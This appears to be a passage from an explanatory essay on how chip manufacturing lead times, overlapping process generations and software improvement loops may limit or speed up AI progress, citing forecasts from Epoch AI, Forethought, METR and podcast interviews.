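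Companies can also build more capacity for a process that already works, which depends more on money and machines than on new ideas. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of an existing factory takes about two years, including a wait of 12 to 18 months for ASML's machines. It puts a new factory at four to five years, longer than TSMC's figure of two to three years because Epoch's estimate includes permits and other preparation.

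Developing a new process is the slowest way to improve chips, and each generation adds fairly little. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times more efficient within the current technology. If the whole gain had to come from new processes that each cut power use by 25% to 30%, as TSMC expects of A14, it would take 13 to 16 generations, or about 40 to 48 years at one every three years. Better chip designs would deliver part of the gain sooner, and AI might find ways to get more from each generation.

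### Why overlapping generations matter

Chipmakers develop several generations at once, so even if a new process takes six years, better AI can bring benefits sooner by speeding up those already in development. Suppose a company starts a new process every three years and each takes six. Processes started in years 0, 3, 6 and 9 would be ready in years 6, 9, 12 and 15. If better AI in year 4 halves the remaining development time for every process, including those not yet started, they would be ready in years 5, 6.5, 9 and 12.

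The first benefit arrives after one year, because AI can help with a process that is nearly finished. But after the first few processes, the interval between them returns to three years. Each later process arrives three years earlier than it otherwise would have, but new processes don't arrive more often. To shorten the interval, the company would have to start projects more often, which takes more engineers (or AI doing their work), more test wafers and more tools. It would also have to begin each process with less experience of the one before.

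### Growth without any new chips

None of these delays applies to the software loop, which can run on chips that companies already own. Its main delay is the roughly three months needed to train a new model, and improvements made after training take less time. But companies need computing power to test ideas. A review cited by Davidson and colleagues puts r for software between 0.5 and 2 after accounting for this need, so the loop could accelerate or fade.

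Forecasters still disagree about the software loop. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI would use a fixed pool of computing power so much better that years of progress would take months. He thinks there is too little evidence for a higher figure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. He expects AI companies to fully automate their research in 2027 or soon after, and progress to accelerate from then on.

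Patel has moved towards the faster view, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The argument rests on automated AI research, which Patel compares with AI's recent success in mathematics because in both fields AI can try a huge number of ideas and check which ones work. A chip process started in 2027 would probably not reach volume production by 2030, even if it took only two thirds of the usual time. Slow ramps are therefore little reason to doubt this forecast, unless automated research needs more computing power than chip factories can supply.

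A software loop could change the hardware loops even if it fades. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and hardware growth then starts slowly. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking before further growth depends on hardware. The second scenario assumes that much better AI can greatly reduce the need for physical tests.

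### Disagreement over chip supply

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by a Samsung engineer who develops AI for an American chip factory, estimates that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, capacity would be only 8% to 11% higher than without the AI. ASML's suppliers would still need time to expand, and factories would still have to run wafers for months to find unforeseen faults. The engineer argues that humanoid robots would add little, even if they took over maintenance and repair.

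The engineer calls the estimate a guess. It covers only two to three years, when most of the new capacity will come from factories and machines that companies have already ordered, so it is of little use for predicting growth over a decade. It is also measured in wafers, so it doesn't include gains from making better chips on the same number of wafers. The engineer would reconsider the estimate if AI could predict yield without test wafers, or if ASML increased its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

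Others think more money could ease these limits. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that factories cost little compared with what companies already spend on AI hardware, so NVIDIA could pay for an entire new process generation. Money would let chipmakers build more factories at once and order tools earlier, which would raise *a* in the delay equation much more than it would shorten *L*.

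In 2026, chip supply was already replacing electricity as the tightest limit on AI computing power, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel predicted that ASML would be the main constraint by 2030. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) had used supply-chain limits to predict growth of 2.25-fold a year through 2027, well below the 3.3-fold average since 2022.

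Epoch AI expects growth in AI computing power to slow because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a cluster and using it. OpenAI's spending trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The estimate assumes that investors wait to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors may not wait, and that builders can sometimes move much faster than usual. For example, xAI finished a data centre with over 100,000 processors in 122 days, though it did not have to build a chip factory.

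A slowdown would also affect forecasts that contain no hardware loop. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for AI to do more than 99% of AI research and development. METR, which evaluates AI models, reached that date by assuming that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Computing power can keep improving at that rate only if chip supply grows rapidly for several more years, and most of that growth will have to come from processes already in production or well into development.
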